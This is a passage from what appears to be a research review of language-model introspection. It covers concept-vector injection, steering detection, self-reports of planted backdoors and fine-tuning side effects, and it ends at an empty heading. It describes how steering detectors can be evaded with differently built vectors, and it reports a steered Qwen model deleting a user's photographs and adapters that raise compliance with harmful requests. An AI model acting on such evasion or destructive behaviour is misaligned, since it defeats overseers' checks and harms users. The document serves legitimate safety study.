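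The baseline has a weakness, though, because asking for the first word that comes to mind may bring up a strong default, such as a word suggested by the grey image, which the vector would have to overcome. A model that has just reported an injected thought may have no such default, so the same vector could produce "bread" more often without the model having any better access to its own state. A further test could tell the model that a researcher has written down a secret word and ask it to guess the word. The model would again have to name a specific but unknown concept, but the prompt would give it no reason to examine its own state. If Gemma still named the injected concept only about 3% of the time, the case for real access to the content would be much stronger.

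### Seen or thought

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues were mainly interested in what psychologists call reality monitoring, the ability to tell what one has perceived from what one has imagined. Gemma was not good at this. It said it could see the injected concept in the blank image in 22.7% of the basic trials, and in 51% when the injection was twice as strong. When the image showed an unrelated object, it reported an injection in only 15.3% of trials and fully succeeded in 2.7%.

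Small changes to the prompt had large effects. One sentence in the standard prompt distinguishes an injected thought from the image. Without that sentence, Gemma's success rate fell from 34.7% to 10.0%, and it claimed to see the concept in 65% of trials. Its success rate fell to zero when the question about the injection came before the one about the image. It also fell to zero with an introduction adapted from Lindsey's, which complicates comparisons between Gemma and Claude.

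Another prompt wording produced a failure much like the one in the gaslight condition. Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects, although the researchers had injected nothing, and it named associations with what it saw, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. The low false-alarm rate of 3 in 972 therefore holds only for particular prompts.

The researchers also injected vectors into the part of the input that represents the image, using concept vectors made from pictures instead of text. Around the first third of the network, these vectors made Gemma say it saw the object in nearly half the trials, but it reported an injection in at most 2%. Random vectors in the same place led it to report an injection in up to 46%. Apparently Gemma accepts an injected vector as part of the picture if it makes sense there and reports an injection if it doesn't,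 which supports the anomaly account. But the random vectors in that comparison were four times as strong as the ones Gemma didn't report, so it may have noticed them only because they were stronger.

### What a mistake about the source proves

One reply to the three-option test is that a monitor can register a state without knowing its source. Someone can be right that a tune is stuck in their head without knowing whether they heard it in a shop or it just came to them. The gaslight prompt also changes a model's activations, as any prompt does, so a model that registers a pull towards sushi and attributes it to an injection is right about its state but wrong about the cause. Singh and colleagues note that some text would probably put a model into much the same state as an injection, so it isn't clear that a model could always tell the two apart.

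In their experiment, however, the model could choose "manipulated prompt" just by reading, because the prompt explicitly describes it as obsessed with sushi. A model that chooses "injection" is failing at reading as much as at self-monitoring. Both right and wrong answers are therefore hard to interpret. One could test reading alone by showing the same prompts to another model, without any injections, and asking it to pick out the manipulated ones. If it also failed, the three-option test would provide little evidence about self-knowledge.

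The hint in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment also suggests that not every oddity makes a model report a thought. A reply of "Bread." to an explanation of the experiment is out of place, but without an injection it never led either model to report one. The gaslight prompts are much more insistent, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that "something unusual" needs a more exact definition.

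The other reply is that a causal bypass is less likely here than with trained traits, because a "bread" vector has no obvious link to the idea of receiving an injection. The new results do little to weaken this argument when it is applied to noticing an injection. If a model says "yes" because it has detected an anomaly, its answer depends on its state in the way that grounding requires. The questions about hands and cows reveal one possible bypass, a bias towards "yes" in prompts of this kind, but that bias was too weak to explain all of Qwen's reports.

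The argument never applied to naming the injected concept, which matters more for explanations than detecting an anomaly. A user who asks why a chatbot recommended a flat would learn little from being told that something unusual had influenced the recommendation.

### Results that would decide between the readings

Injecting two concepts at different times could help show whether a model reads the content of its state. Researchers could ask a model what was on its mind before it began to answer, injecting "bread" while it reads the question and "volcano" while it writes the answer. If naming comes from steering during the answer, the model should say "volcano". If it says "bread", it must be using something left over from the earlier state. Researchers would also need to run the same injections while asking for any word at all, because "bread" might be the stronger vector. Grading wrong answers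 by their closeness to the injected concept, instead of counting all near misses as correct, would show whether models can partly read the concept.

To test whether a model detects injections in particular, researchers need to separate injections from the signs that usually accompany them. For a detector like their threshold rule, which responds to unusually large activations, Singh and colleagues suggest testing large activations without an injection and injections that leave activations at a normal size. If the model's reports track activation size, it is detecting size. If they track the injections in both cases, that is evidence against the view that the model detects only an anomaly.

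Neither test would establish second-order computation. For that, Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model uses the signal as information about its own processing, for instance by becoming less confident in an answer it gave during an injection. They also want evidence from inside the network that the monitoring process is separate from the one it monitors. If disabling a component stopped a model from reporting a "bread" injection but left it just as inclined to talk about bread, that component would be a good candidate for a monitor. Researchers would still have to show that it didn't merely carry the word "yes".

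## How injection reports are computed and what training adds

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a search for such a component in Gemma3-27B. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and asked Lindsey's question. Gemma reported an injected thought in about 38% of these trials and in none of the controls. But the lack of false reports depends on small details of the prompt. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10, and found that opening with "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples.

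To study how the model names an injected thought separately from whether it detects one, the researchers started its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let the model finish it.

### How an injection switches off the default "no"

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each position separately. The researchers replaced the MLP's output with its average from trials without an injection, one layer at a time, for every layer after the injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. That MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its output from an injection trial into a trial without one. Replacing the output of whole attention layers had little effect on detection.

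They then used transcoders, which approximate an MLP with many simpler features, to find out what these layers respond to. Two groups of features stood out. "Gates" push the answer towards "No". They are most active when nothing has been injected and become quieter when the researchers add a vector, whether in its original direction or reversed. "Evidence carriers" become more active as the injection gets stronger, but each responds only to certain directions. One is related to geology and responds to "granite", for example, while others usually respond to interjections. The circuit works roughly like this:

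1. The injected vector activates many evidence carriers, mostly in the first layers after the injection.
2. Together, the carriers suppress the gates, which are in layers 45 to 61.
3. With the gates quiet, there is less pushing the answer towards "No".
4. The model can now answer "Yes".

There is strong evidence that the gates contribute to detection. When the researchers reset the top 200 gates to their normal levels during injection trials, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they set the gates to their injection-trial levels without injecting anything, Gemma reported a thought in up to 25.1% of trials. The carriers' role is harder to test because there are hundreds of thousands of them and each contributes little. But removing all the carriers that feed the most important gate roughly doubled that gate's activity.

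The 200 features that push most strongly towards "Yes" had no comparable effect, so the injection seems to work by removing a "no" rather than adding a "yes". This is only partly reassuring, because many of the gates are also active around negative answers to other questions. If an injection suppresses them there too, it could turn a weak "no" into a "yes".

The researchers also tested whether detection depends on a single direction that favours "yes". If it did, for any two concepts A and B, the model could notice the vector A − B or its reverse, B − A, but not both. Gemma noticed both vectors for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

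A gate that becomes less active in response to many different disturbances can't by itself identify the injected concept. Naming the concept seems to be a largely separate process. Resetting the gates removed most of the detection but reduced naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection was best for injections near the middle of the network, while naming kept improving for injections in later layers. These results fit the view that models mostly detect an anomaly, but they also show that the detector is more elaborate than a threshold on activation size.

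### Why preference training matters

Like the base models Lindsey tested, the base version of Gemma couldn't distinguish injection trials from controls. It reported a thought in about 40% of injection trials and 42.3% of controls.

To find out when this changes, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released copies from each stage of training. The base model and the version trained to imitate good answers both had many false positives. The version then trained with DPO on pairs of better and worse answers was the first with almost none. The researchers also trained the imitation-trained version further in several ways, using the same 5,000 preference pairs. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a negative number means the model reported injected thoughts more often when there were none than when there were.

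| Further training | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| None | -11.5 points |
| Imitating the better answers | -13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with better and worse swapped at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with better and worse always swapped | -21.8 |

The ability to detect injections depended on the contrast between better and worse answers in the training pairs. The subject hardly mattered, as the ability persisted when the researchers left out all the pairs about any single subject, such as maths, code or safety. Nobody trained OLMo to detect injections, so the ability is a by-product of ordinary training. The researchers don't know why it arises, and they couldn't fully reproduce it in Gemma, where DPO on the base model gave at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's released assistant.

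### Getting more reports from the same model

Assistant training also teaches many models to deny having thoughts, which could hide some detections. The researchers tested this by removing from Gemma's activations the direction associated with refusing requests. At a lower injection strength than before, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

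Some or all of this gain may be a greater willingness to say "yes". Signal detection theory separates willingness from the ability to tell two cases apart. It assumes that the model says "yes" when some internal signal passes a threshold, and measures the ability as

$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false positive rate})$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. After the change, $d'$ was about 1.8. If the original model's true false positive rate was 0.1%, which could easily look like zero in a test, its $d'$ was also about 1.8. In that case Gemma had become no better at detecting injections and had only lowered its threshold. But this would still support the researchers' claim that the ordinary model notices more than it reports.

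They also trained a single bias vector, which they added to the output of one MLP on every trial. The training data covered 400 concepts, with correct answers that named the concept or denied any injection. On 100 new concepts, the best such vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and successful naming by 54.7, without false positives, which a greater readiness to say "yes" to anything would probably have produced. As with the bias vector trained for introspection adapters, the information that identifies the injected concept must come mostly from the model itself.

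### Concepts injected only into earlier text

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector stayed active while Claude answered, so it could directly influence the answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) switched the vector off before asking the question. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model intended mainly for programming.

As a transformer reads, it stores numbers called keys and values for each word at every layer, which later words use to retrieve information from earlier ones. The researchers injected a vector representing a concept into the middle third of the network while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector, kept the stored keys and values, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. Because the reply was fixed, its text could not have revealed the concept, so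 any effect on the model's answer had to come through the stored keys and values.

They supplied the words "The answer is" and read off the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as the next word, so the model didn't write an answer to this question either. A model calculates these probabilities anyway, so one run gives the exact figure. It would take tens of thousands of written answers to detect a rise from 0.2% to 0.3%.

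With only a plain description of the experiment, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explains how a transformer could access its earlier states and includes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, an injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. Texts of similar length about gardening or the history of human introspection helped much less.

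Results with other prompts make it doubtful that the model needed to learn how introspection works. The researchers compared prompts by balanced accuracy, the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so chance is 50%. The document about introspection raised balanced accuracy from 50% to 70%. Asking only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", without explaining any mechanism, gave 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless Latin filler. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because the model now said "yes" to almost everything.

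The experiment also includes the harder control questions that Lindsey's lacked. Injections barely affected answers to easy questions, but they changed the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With some prompts, injections affected answers to these questions more than answers to the question about injected thoughts, though the largest effect on the injected-thoughts question was 39.1 points.

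### A signal that fades before the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the model's final word-choosing step to its earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. They suggest that Gemma's gates may be a counterpart to this, but haven't tested whether the same kind of feature is responsible. The last layers are as much part of the model as the earlier ones, so the earlier "yes" isn't necessarily what the model would say if the suppression were removed.

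For naming, the researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, shuffled each time, and read the probabilities of the digits near the end of the network. They measured how much the answer reveals about the injected concept by the mutual information

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - H(\text{answer} \mid \text{injected concept})$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. Perfect identification would give $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. With the original description of the experiment, the document about introspection raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05. The model nearly always identified "programming", but it also gave that answer in 43% of all trials, and it almost never identified "bread" or "cats". The highest score, 1.66 bits, came from a poetically worded prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that naming was best where detection was at chance. A concept can evidently persist in the stored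 values, and influence a choice from a list, without the model recognizing that anyone put it there.

### Training models to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect and name injected concepts, an ability that earlier experiments had only tested for. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters on injections of 500 concepts, made about two-thirds of the way through each network. In half the detection examples, the correct answer named the injected concept. The other half had no injection, a random vector, or a concept that didn't match the one suggested by the prompt. They also mixed in as many ordinary instructions as detection examples to preserve the models' other abilities.

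On 121 new concepts, Qwen 2.5 32B did best, detecting 95.5% of injections and naming 71.2% of the concepts. Before training, it had detected 7.9% of injections. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% and named 29.1%. None of the models reported an injection in trials without one, but 125 such trials could easily miss a false positive rate of 2%. In a separate test of different injection positions, Gemma 2 9B had false positive rates of 4% to 6%.

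A model that reports whether its activations have changed should say "yes" when a random vector is injected, but the training treated that answer as a mistake. After training, Gemma denied an injection in 94% of trials with a random vector. It had learned to detect vectors like the ones it was trained to report, rather than any change in its activations.

Tests with vectors made by other methods confirm this. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that Gemma detected 96% of vectors when their average cosine similarity to the kind used in training was .91, 64% when it was .70, and only 1% when it was .29, even though all the vectors had the same length. Someone who wanted to steer the model unnoticed could therefore make the vectors with a different method.

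A fairly simple detector could produce these results. Suppose the activations normally vary with covariance $\Sigma$, and someone adds a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$. The best detector for that vector then has a signal-to-noise ratio of

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

An injection is easy to detect if it is strong or lies in a direction where the activations normally vary little. Naming the injected concept requires only a set of detectors, one for each direction. The formula also predicts that detection rises sharply with strength, and in Gemma the detection rate rose from 0% at strength 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

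### The cost of detection training

Gemma lost much of its general ability in the training. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the adapter to 90% strength preserved detection but raised the maths score only to 33.2%. The Qwen models lost less general ability, but even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%.

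Detecting an injection also did not help the models resist it. When the researchers injected vectors that favoured a wrong answer to a factual question, Qwen 2.5 32B gave that answer in 34.8% of trials after training, compared with 21.2% before. Part of the increase arose because the original model often produced gibberish at high injection strengths, while the trained model stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer, but learning to report steering may still not make a model harder to steer.

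### Whether training reveals or installs the ability

Fonseca Rivera and Africa believe that training redirects a computation the model already had. In the trained Gemma, the changes caused by injecting different concepts start in different directions and gradually turn towards a shared one, which triggers a report of steering. A single linear formula predicts most of this movement. A similar formula works for the original model, but the changes there don't end up in a direction that triggers a report.

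This is weak evidence for a hidden ability to detect injections. Any network passes a disturbance on to later layers, and a predictable result doesn't mean that the network was using it to monitor itself. The bias vector in Gemma3-27B is better evidence, because a constant vector can't hold a separate rule for each concept, whereas a LoRA adapter spread across the network can. The adapter's poor transfer to other vectors and its large side effects suggest that much of what it adds is a new detector, even if that detector relies on signals that were already there.

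### Information in an untrained network

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe can find in a model's activations with what the model can report, at several points in its initial training. They showed OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations at the words of one, and asked which sentence had been altered. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. Their probe was a linear classifier that predicted the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt.

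| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion words or word fragments | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The model contained the information almost from the start but could report it only much later. Although the comparison favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model was given none, the early model clearly contained the answer.

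The probe also found the right sentence 37.2% of the time in an untrained network with random weights. Even in such a network, attention carries traces of a disturbance to later words. In a further test that included no question, the traces were still detectable 256 words or word fragments later. We wouldn't say that an untrained network knows which of its sentences was altered, so finding information with a probe can't show that a model has self-knowledge. It shows only that the model contains information a report could use.

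Rubin and colleagues gave the base model no option of saying that nothing had happened, so its 89.6% doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that base models can't tell injection trials from controls. Perhaps preference training mainly teaches a model when to say "no", and not how to find the disturbance. The 89.6% also comes from favourable conditions, because the researchers added a vector four times as long as a typical activation right after the first layer. When they injected at the same relative strength six layers later, the model was right only 37.7% of the time.

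### An injected pain state that models rarely name

A sentence number matters only to the experimenter, but Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected a "pain direction" that changes what a model does. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had built this direction by contrasting sentences about pain with sentences about fear, sadness and other states. The name refers to those sentences and doesn't imply that a model suffers. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain direction, 29% with a sadness direction and 0% without an injection.

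Ferrara tested this model and two smaller ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He added the direction while each model did a neutral task, then asked whether anything had changed. The answer choices were pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. What a model writes while steered can reveal its state, so he also asked the question after the same conversation with the direction removed. Only a higher rate of correct reports than in that baseline would count as evidence that the model had access to its state.

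The models almost never named what was injected. Qwen2.5-32B didn't name the injected pain in any of 2,880 trials. Yet a probe on the activations just before the report distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy in every model. With the vector removed, the same method reached only 58% to 77%.

Leaving the vector on while the model answered made little difference at about the original strength, where the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports, but it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages that Ferrara presented as someone else's writing. The experiments with risk vectors lacked this comparison, which shows that the vector affected the model's descriptions of other text as well as of itself. The results for fear sometimes differed. Qwen2.5-7B named it in 37.2% of reports about itself but in 7.5% of judgements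 about the passages, so some states may show up in self-reports more easily than others.

The usual answer was that nothing had changed, which no choice of label can explain. Still, "pain" may have been the wrong word. When Llama completed sentences about its feelings under the pain direction, it often wrote "guilty" or "worthless" but never used words for physical pain. A model in that state might reasonably not choose "pain" from a list.

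Ferrara then trained LoRA adapters to report the injected state, using conversations whose text was the same whatever he injected. On new tasks, the adapters named the trained states correctly every time. But when he trained Qwen2.5-7B on six directions and tested it on five others, it named them correctly 0% to 6% of the time in the format it had learned. It reported nothing for a calm direction, and called sadness "pain" in every trial.

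## How the cases compare, and what they say about reasons nobody planted

The table below compares seven of the main experiments. "Before" and "after" refer to training a model to give correct reports.

| Study and planted cause | How researchers confirmed it | What they asked for | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False positives | Nearest test on native reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
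| Plunkett and colleagues: random preference weights in GPT-4o | Regression on new choices | Five numbers | Correlation of .54 | Correlation of .74 | No such measure | Preferences nobody trained in: .46 before, .71 after |
| Atkinson and colleagues: similar weights in Qwen3-32B | Match between choices and targets | Five numbers | Correlation of .83 in the run studied | Not tried | No such measure | Most untrained models beat chance, perhaps through common sense |
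| Shen and colleagues: backdoors in 7B and 8B models | Behaviour with and without the trigger | The trigger | Overlap of .008 or less | Overlap of about .54 to 1.00 | Not reported | None |
| *Introspection Adapters*: habits, roles and backdoors in Qwen3-14B | Filtered training examples, tests of behaviour | Any unusual behaviour | Under 10% of answers | 77.3% of answers | Frequent | Behaviour that was there before the adapter's training: 8% and 10% |
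| Vaugrante and colleagues: wrong trivia answers in GPT-4.1 | Harmfulness of new answers | Self-ratings from 0 (good) to 1 (bad) | Rose from .04 to .53 | Not tried | No such measure | General harmfulness, a by-product of the training |
| Lindsey: concept vectors in Claude Opus 4.1 | Known by construction | Whether there was an injected thought, and what it was | About 20% of trials | Not tried | None in 100 trials | None; asked only about "anything unusual", it rarely named the concept |
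| Fonseca Rivera and Africa: concept vectors in Qwen 2.5 32B | Known by construction | The same | Detected 7.9% | Detected 95.5%, named 71.2% | None in 125 trials | None |

These results can't be ranked against one another because they use different measures. A correlation can be high when answers are only roughly right, so GPT-4o could reach .54 without stating any weight exactly. A verbalization rate counts each answer as right or wrong, and depends on how strict the judge is and how many behaviours the model might plausibly have named. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a model that always said "yes" would have a detection rate of 100%.

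The same knowledge can produce very different scores, depending on whether a model guesses or declines to answer. If a model reported the weights perfectly for one character in five and gave random numbers with the same spread for the rest, it would be right about 20% of the time, like Opus 4.1, and its reports would correlate with the true weights at about .2. If it declined to answer for the rest, the correlation for the remaining reports would be 1.

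Results are safer to compare within a row, where the model and the scale stay the same. GPT-4o's reports of native preferences improved slightly more than its reports of planted ones. Models with introspection adapters stated behaviours that were there before the adapter's training less than half as often as behaviours that researchers added afterwards.

### How planted causes differ from native ones

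A model organism usually has one planted habit, or a few, so a question about unusual behaviour has an obvious answer. An ordinary chatbot has many dispositions, and several of them may affect a single recommendation. Researchers usually plant causes last, so no later training has blended them with anything else. Planted causes also tend to be strong, because researchers want an effect they can measure. Often a single LoRA adapter carries the planted cause, so researchers have a copy of the model without it, whereas nobody has a copy of GPT-4o that lacks only its preference for quiet vacuum cleaners.

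Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that a planted cause can be easy to read from a model's activations. They examined 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

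The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five positions, they calculated the average difference in the middle layer's activations:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\right)$$

where $x_n$ is a text sample and $j$ is a position in it. They then translated this difference into words and also used it as a steering vector. For an organism trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". The steered cat lover, asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, offered a "cozy cat coffee".

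They gave these results to an investigator agent based on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to the two models. The agent identified at least the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms and earned a grade of 4 or 5 out of 5 for 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models reached 39% and 1%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If all the training examples concern cakes, the model can predict them better by keeping the idea of baking slightly active all the time. To test this, they replaced the organism's activation along the trace with the original model's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and improved predictions on unrelated text in two.

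Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind, and fine-tuning for a broader field left a weaker one. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared the organisms with the base model from before chat training, so the planted trace stood out even among the changes that chat training had made.

The trace appears even on unrelated text, so it is probably also there when someone asks the model about itself. A constant push towards "cats" could make a model mention cats without detecting its preference for them, just as a "bread" vector can make it mention bread. A correct report from such a model may mainly show that the planted cause was unusually prominent. Most reasons that nobody planted come from broader training and may not be as prominent.

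This objection is weaker against the results with random preference weights than against the results with a single habit. A single constant direction could carry "cats" or "risk", but it can't hold one set of random weights for Macbeth and another for Thor.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakens the trace. One unrelated sample for every ten training documents clearly weakened it, and with equal numbers of each, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded 2. But the mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. The organisms in *Introspection Adapters* had some ordinary responses mixed into their training, which may have weakened their traces too.

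Researchers could measure how much the trace helps self-reports by fine-tuning the same habit into several models, with a different amount of unrelated text mixed into each model's training data. They would keep only the models that show the habit equally often and ask them about it. If the reports got worse as the trace faded, existing tests would probably overstate how well models can report reasons nobody planted.

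### Side effects that nobody intended

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways its developer never wanted. A company might train a customer-service model on ordinary conversations and find that it now refuses fewer harmful requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained introspection adapters to report such side effects. They downloaded 213 fine-tuning adapters, 121 for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B, from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Judging by their names, these adapters were made for purposes including medical advice, translation into Amharic and talking like a pirate.

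Nobody had recorded how these adapters affected safety, so the researchers measured it. They gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a judge model scored every response from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. The side effect of adapter $i$ in category $c$ is the change in the average score,

$$\Delta e_{i,c} = e_c(M_i) - e_c(M_0)$$

where $M_0$ is the original model and $M_i$ is the model with the adapter. A rise of at least .08 counted as slightly riskier and a rise of at least .60 as substantially riskier, with matching limits for safer. The models then had to answer questions such as "How did your safety boundaries shift for cyberattacks and malware?"

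Yoshida and colleagues compared an ordinary introspection adapter with their own design, DAIA, which receives the original model's output and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs. They also trained a probe to predict the answer from the model's activations. The table shows how often each method got the direction right (safer, unchanged or riskier) for fine-tuned models outside the training set.

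| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Model without introspection training | 12.9% | 22.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary introspection adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

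With familiar categories, DAIA scored about 7 or 8 points above a baseline of always giving the most common answer. With new categories, the ordinary adapter scored below that baseline, while DAIA beat it by 8 points on Qwen but only 1 on Gemma. On a measure that gives each of the three answers equal weight, DAIA scored 26.3 on Gemma, below the 31.3 for random guessing.

The very low scores without introspection training don't show that these models were worse than chance at judging themselves. An answer counted only if it contained exactly one of five set phrases, such as "slightly riskier". The published questions don't list these phrases, so a model could describe its change correctly in other words and get no credit.

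The tests on new models are also small, with 12 fine-tuned versions of Qwen and 9 of Gemma. Some of the answers counted as correct may be wrong, because three of the four new categories contain only 20 to 35 requests. With 20 requests, one response moving from a score of 1 to 3 raises the average by .10, which is enough to change the label from "largely unchanged" to "slightly riskier". Repeating the safety tests would show how often the labels change by chance.

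The introspection adapters did better at a second task, writing longer reports about how a model's behaviour had changed. A judge compared these with ten reference reports that another model had written after reading the responses. Both kinds of adapter greatly improved the reports in every setting, although scores were lower for new categories. This is encouraging, because a developer would learn more from a description of what changed than from the word "riskier".

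Some evidence also suggests that the reports depend on the fine-tuned weights. The researchers chose ten pairs of models in which one had become safer, the other had become riskier, and both reported this correctly. The models in each pair received the same questions and differed only in their fine-tuning, so the question alone could not explain their opposite answers. Swapping activations between them could shift the answer from "safer" towards "riskier" or back.

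But the introspection adapter may detect the kind of fine-tuning and predict its side effects from that. If most of the medical adapters in its training set had weakened refusals, it could report weakened refusals for a new one. A useful control would be to tell an outside model only what each adapter was for and ask it to predict the change in safety. If the outside model predicted it as accurately, there would be little reason to think the fine-tuned models had examined their own tendency to refuse.

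With a probe, someone who has access to the activations can often do as well as the adapters. The probe beat both adapters on average when the models were familiar but the categories were new. Yoshida and colleagues accept that the classification results alone don't show a clear practical advantage for introspection training.

These side effects are closer to native reasons than planted habits are, because in most cases nobody chose them, though the collection includes some research model organisms, such as several trained on false facts. But each side effect is still a recent change stored in one adapter, and researchers can compare the model before and after. The training examples were side effects too, so the study can't show whether practice on planted causes prepares a model to report unplanted ones.

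### Reasons that researchers measure

Researchers don't have to change a model to learn something about why it gives an answer. They can remove part of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Li, Guo and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used measurements like this to train models on three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a given internal feature?
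- If activations from "Rome is the capital of" replace some of those for "Paris is the capital of", does the answer change, and to what?
- If a multiple-choice question comes with a hint such as "The answer is B", what would the model answer without it, and would that be a change?

The question about hints is the closest to asking a chatbot for its reasons. The researchers supplied the hint but did not train the model to follow it. They worded it so that removing it changed the model's answer on roughly half of the questions. Before training, Qwen3-8B said that its answer would change only 8.6% of the time.

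Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained to explain both themselves and each other, as a test of privileged access. The table shows how often the whole explanation was correct.

| Question | Model explained | Trained on itself | Other model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Replacing activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
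| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model explained itself better than the other model did, so the results can't be due to one model being better at explaining in general. The hint results also can't be due to an unfamiliar activation format, the objection Singh and colleagues raised, because both models saw only ordinary text.

The hint results may not involve much reflection on reasons, though. Whether or not the answer changes, the correct explanation states what the model would answer without the hint. Qwen can get most of this right by answering the question again while ignoring the hint, and Llama is bound to be worse at that because it makes different mistakes. Having the same weights as the model being explained is therefore an advantage, but answering again doesn't show why the model gave its original answer.

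Similarly, in the test with replaced activations, Qwen gave the correct explanation 59.9% of the time when Li and colleagues trained it without access to the replacement activation, and 64.0% with access. Most of its success therefore came from the text, the position of the replacement or regularities in the data.

Closely related models explained a model's internal features as well as the model itself did. A judge gave Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features an average of 76.2 out of 100. The older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 on the same features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. In another test, the chat version of Gemma-2-9B described the base version's features better than the base version did, at 57.1 against 43.5. Li and colleagues found that explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled those of the model they described. So an explainer seems to benefit from having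 similar activations, and doesn't need to be the same model.

Training a model on itself also needed fewer examples. With 0.8% of the feature descriptions, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were also lower. This is useful whether or not we call it introspection, because correct descriptions take a lot of resources to produce.

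Researchers who plant a cause know what they tried to put in but must check that the model learned it, while those who measure a cause start from what the model does but may measure it wrongly. A human reviewer examined 100 feature descriptions that had received the lowest score and blamed the explainer for only about 27% of the failures. Another 18% involved features that rarely activate, and most of the rest came from poor reference descriptions. One reference described a feature as concerning technical terms, when it actually responded to contrasts such as "rather than".

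A model trained on such descriptions may learn to repeat the measuring method's mistakes and then score well on a test that contains the same mistakes. Removing a hint has less of this problem because anyone can see whether the answer changes. But it shows only whether the hint made a difference, not how the model used it or what else affected the choice.

### The case for transfer

If a model can report a planted cause, it probably uses some machinery that existed before the planting. The caution vector that Wang and colleagues studied seems to amplify an idea of caution that the model already had. Adding a single constant vector was also enough to make models report more of their habits and injected concepts. If a preference for caution learned in ordinary training uses the same representation as a planted one, there is no obvious reason why the machinery would report only the planted one.

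Some evidence fits this. Training GPT-4o on planted weights also improved its reports of preferences that nobody had trained into it. OLMo learned to distinguish injections from control trials during ordinary preference training, although nobody had taught it to. Qwen's accuracy on hints shows that training can improve reports about a tendency the researchers didn't plant, even if much of that success comes from re-answering the question.

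### The case against transfer

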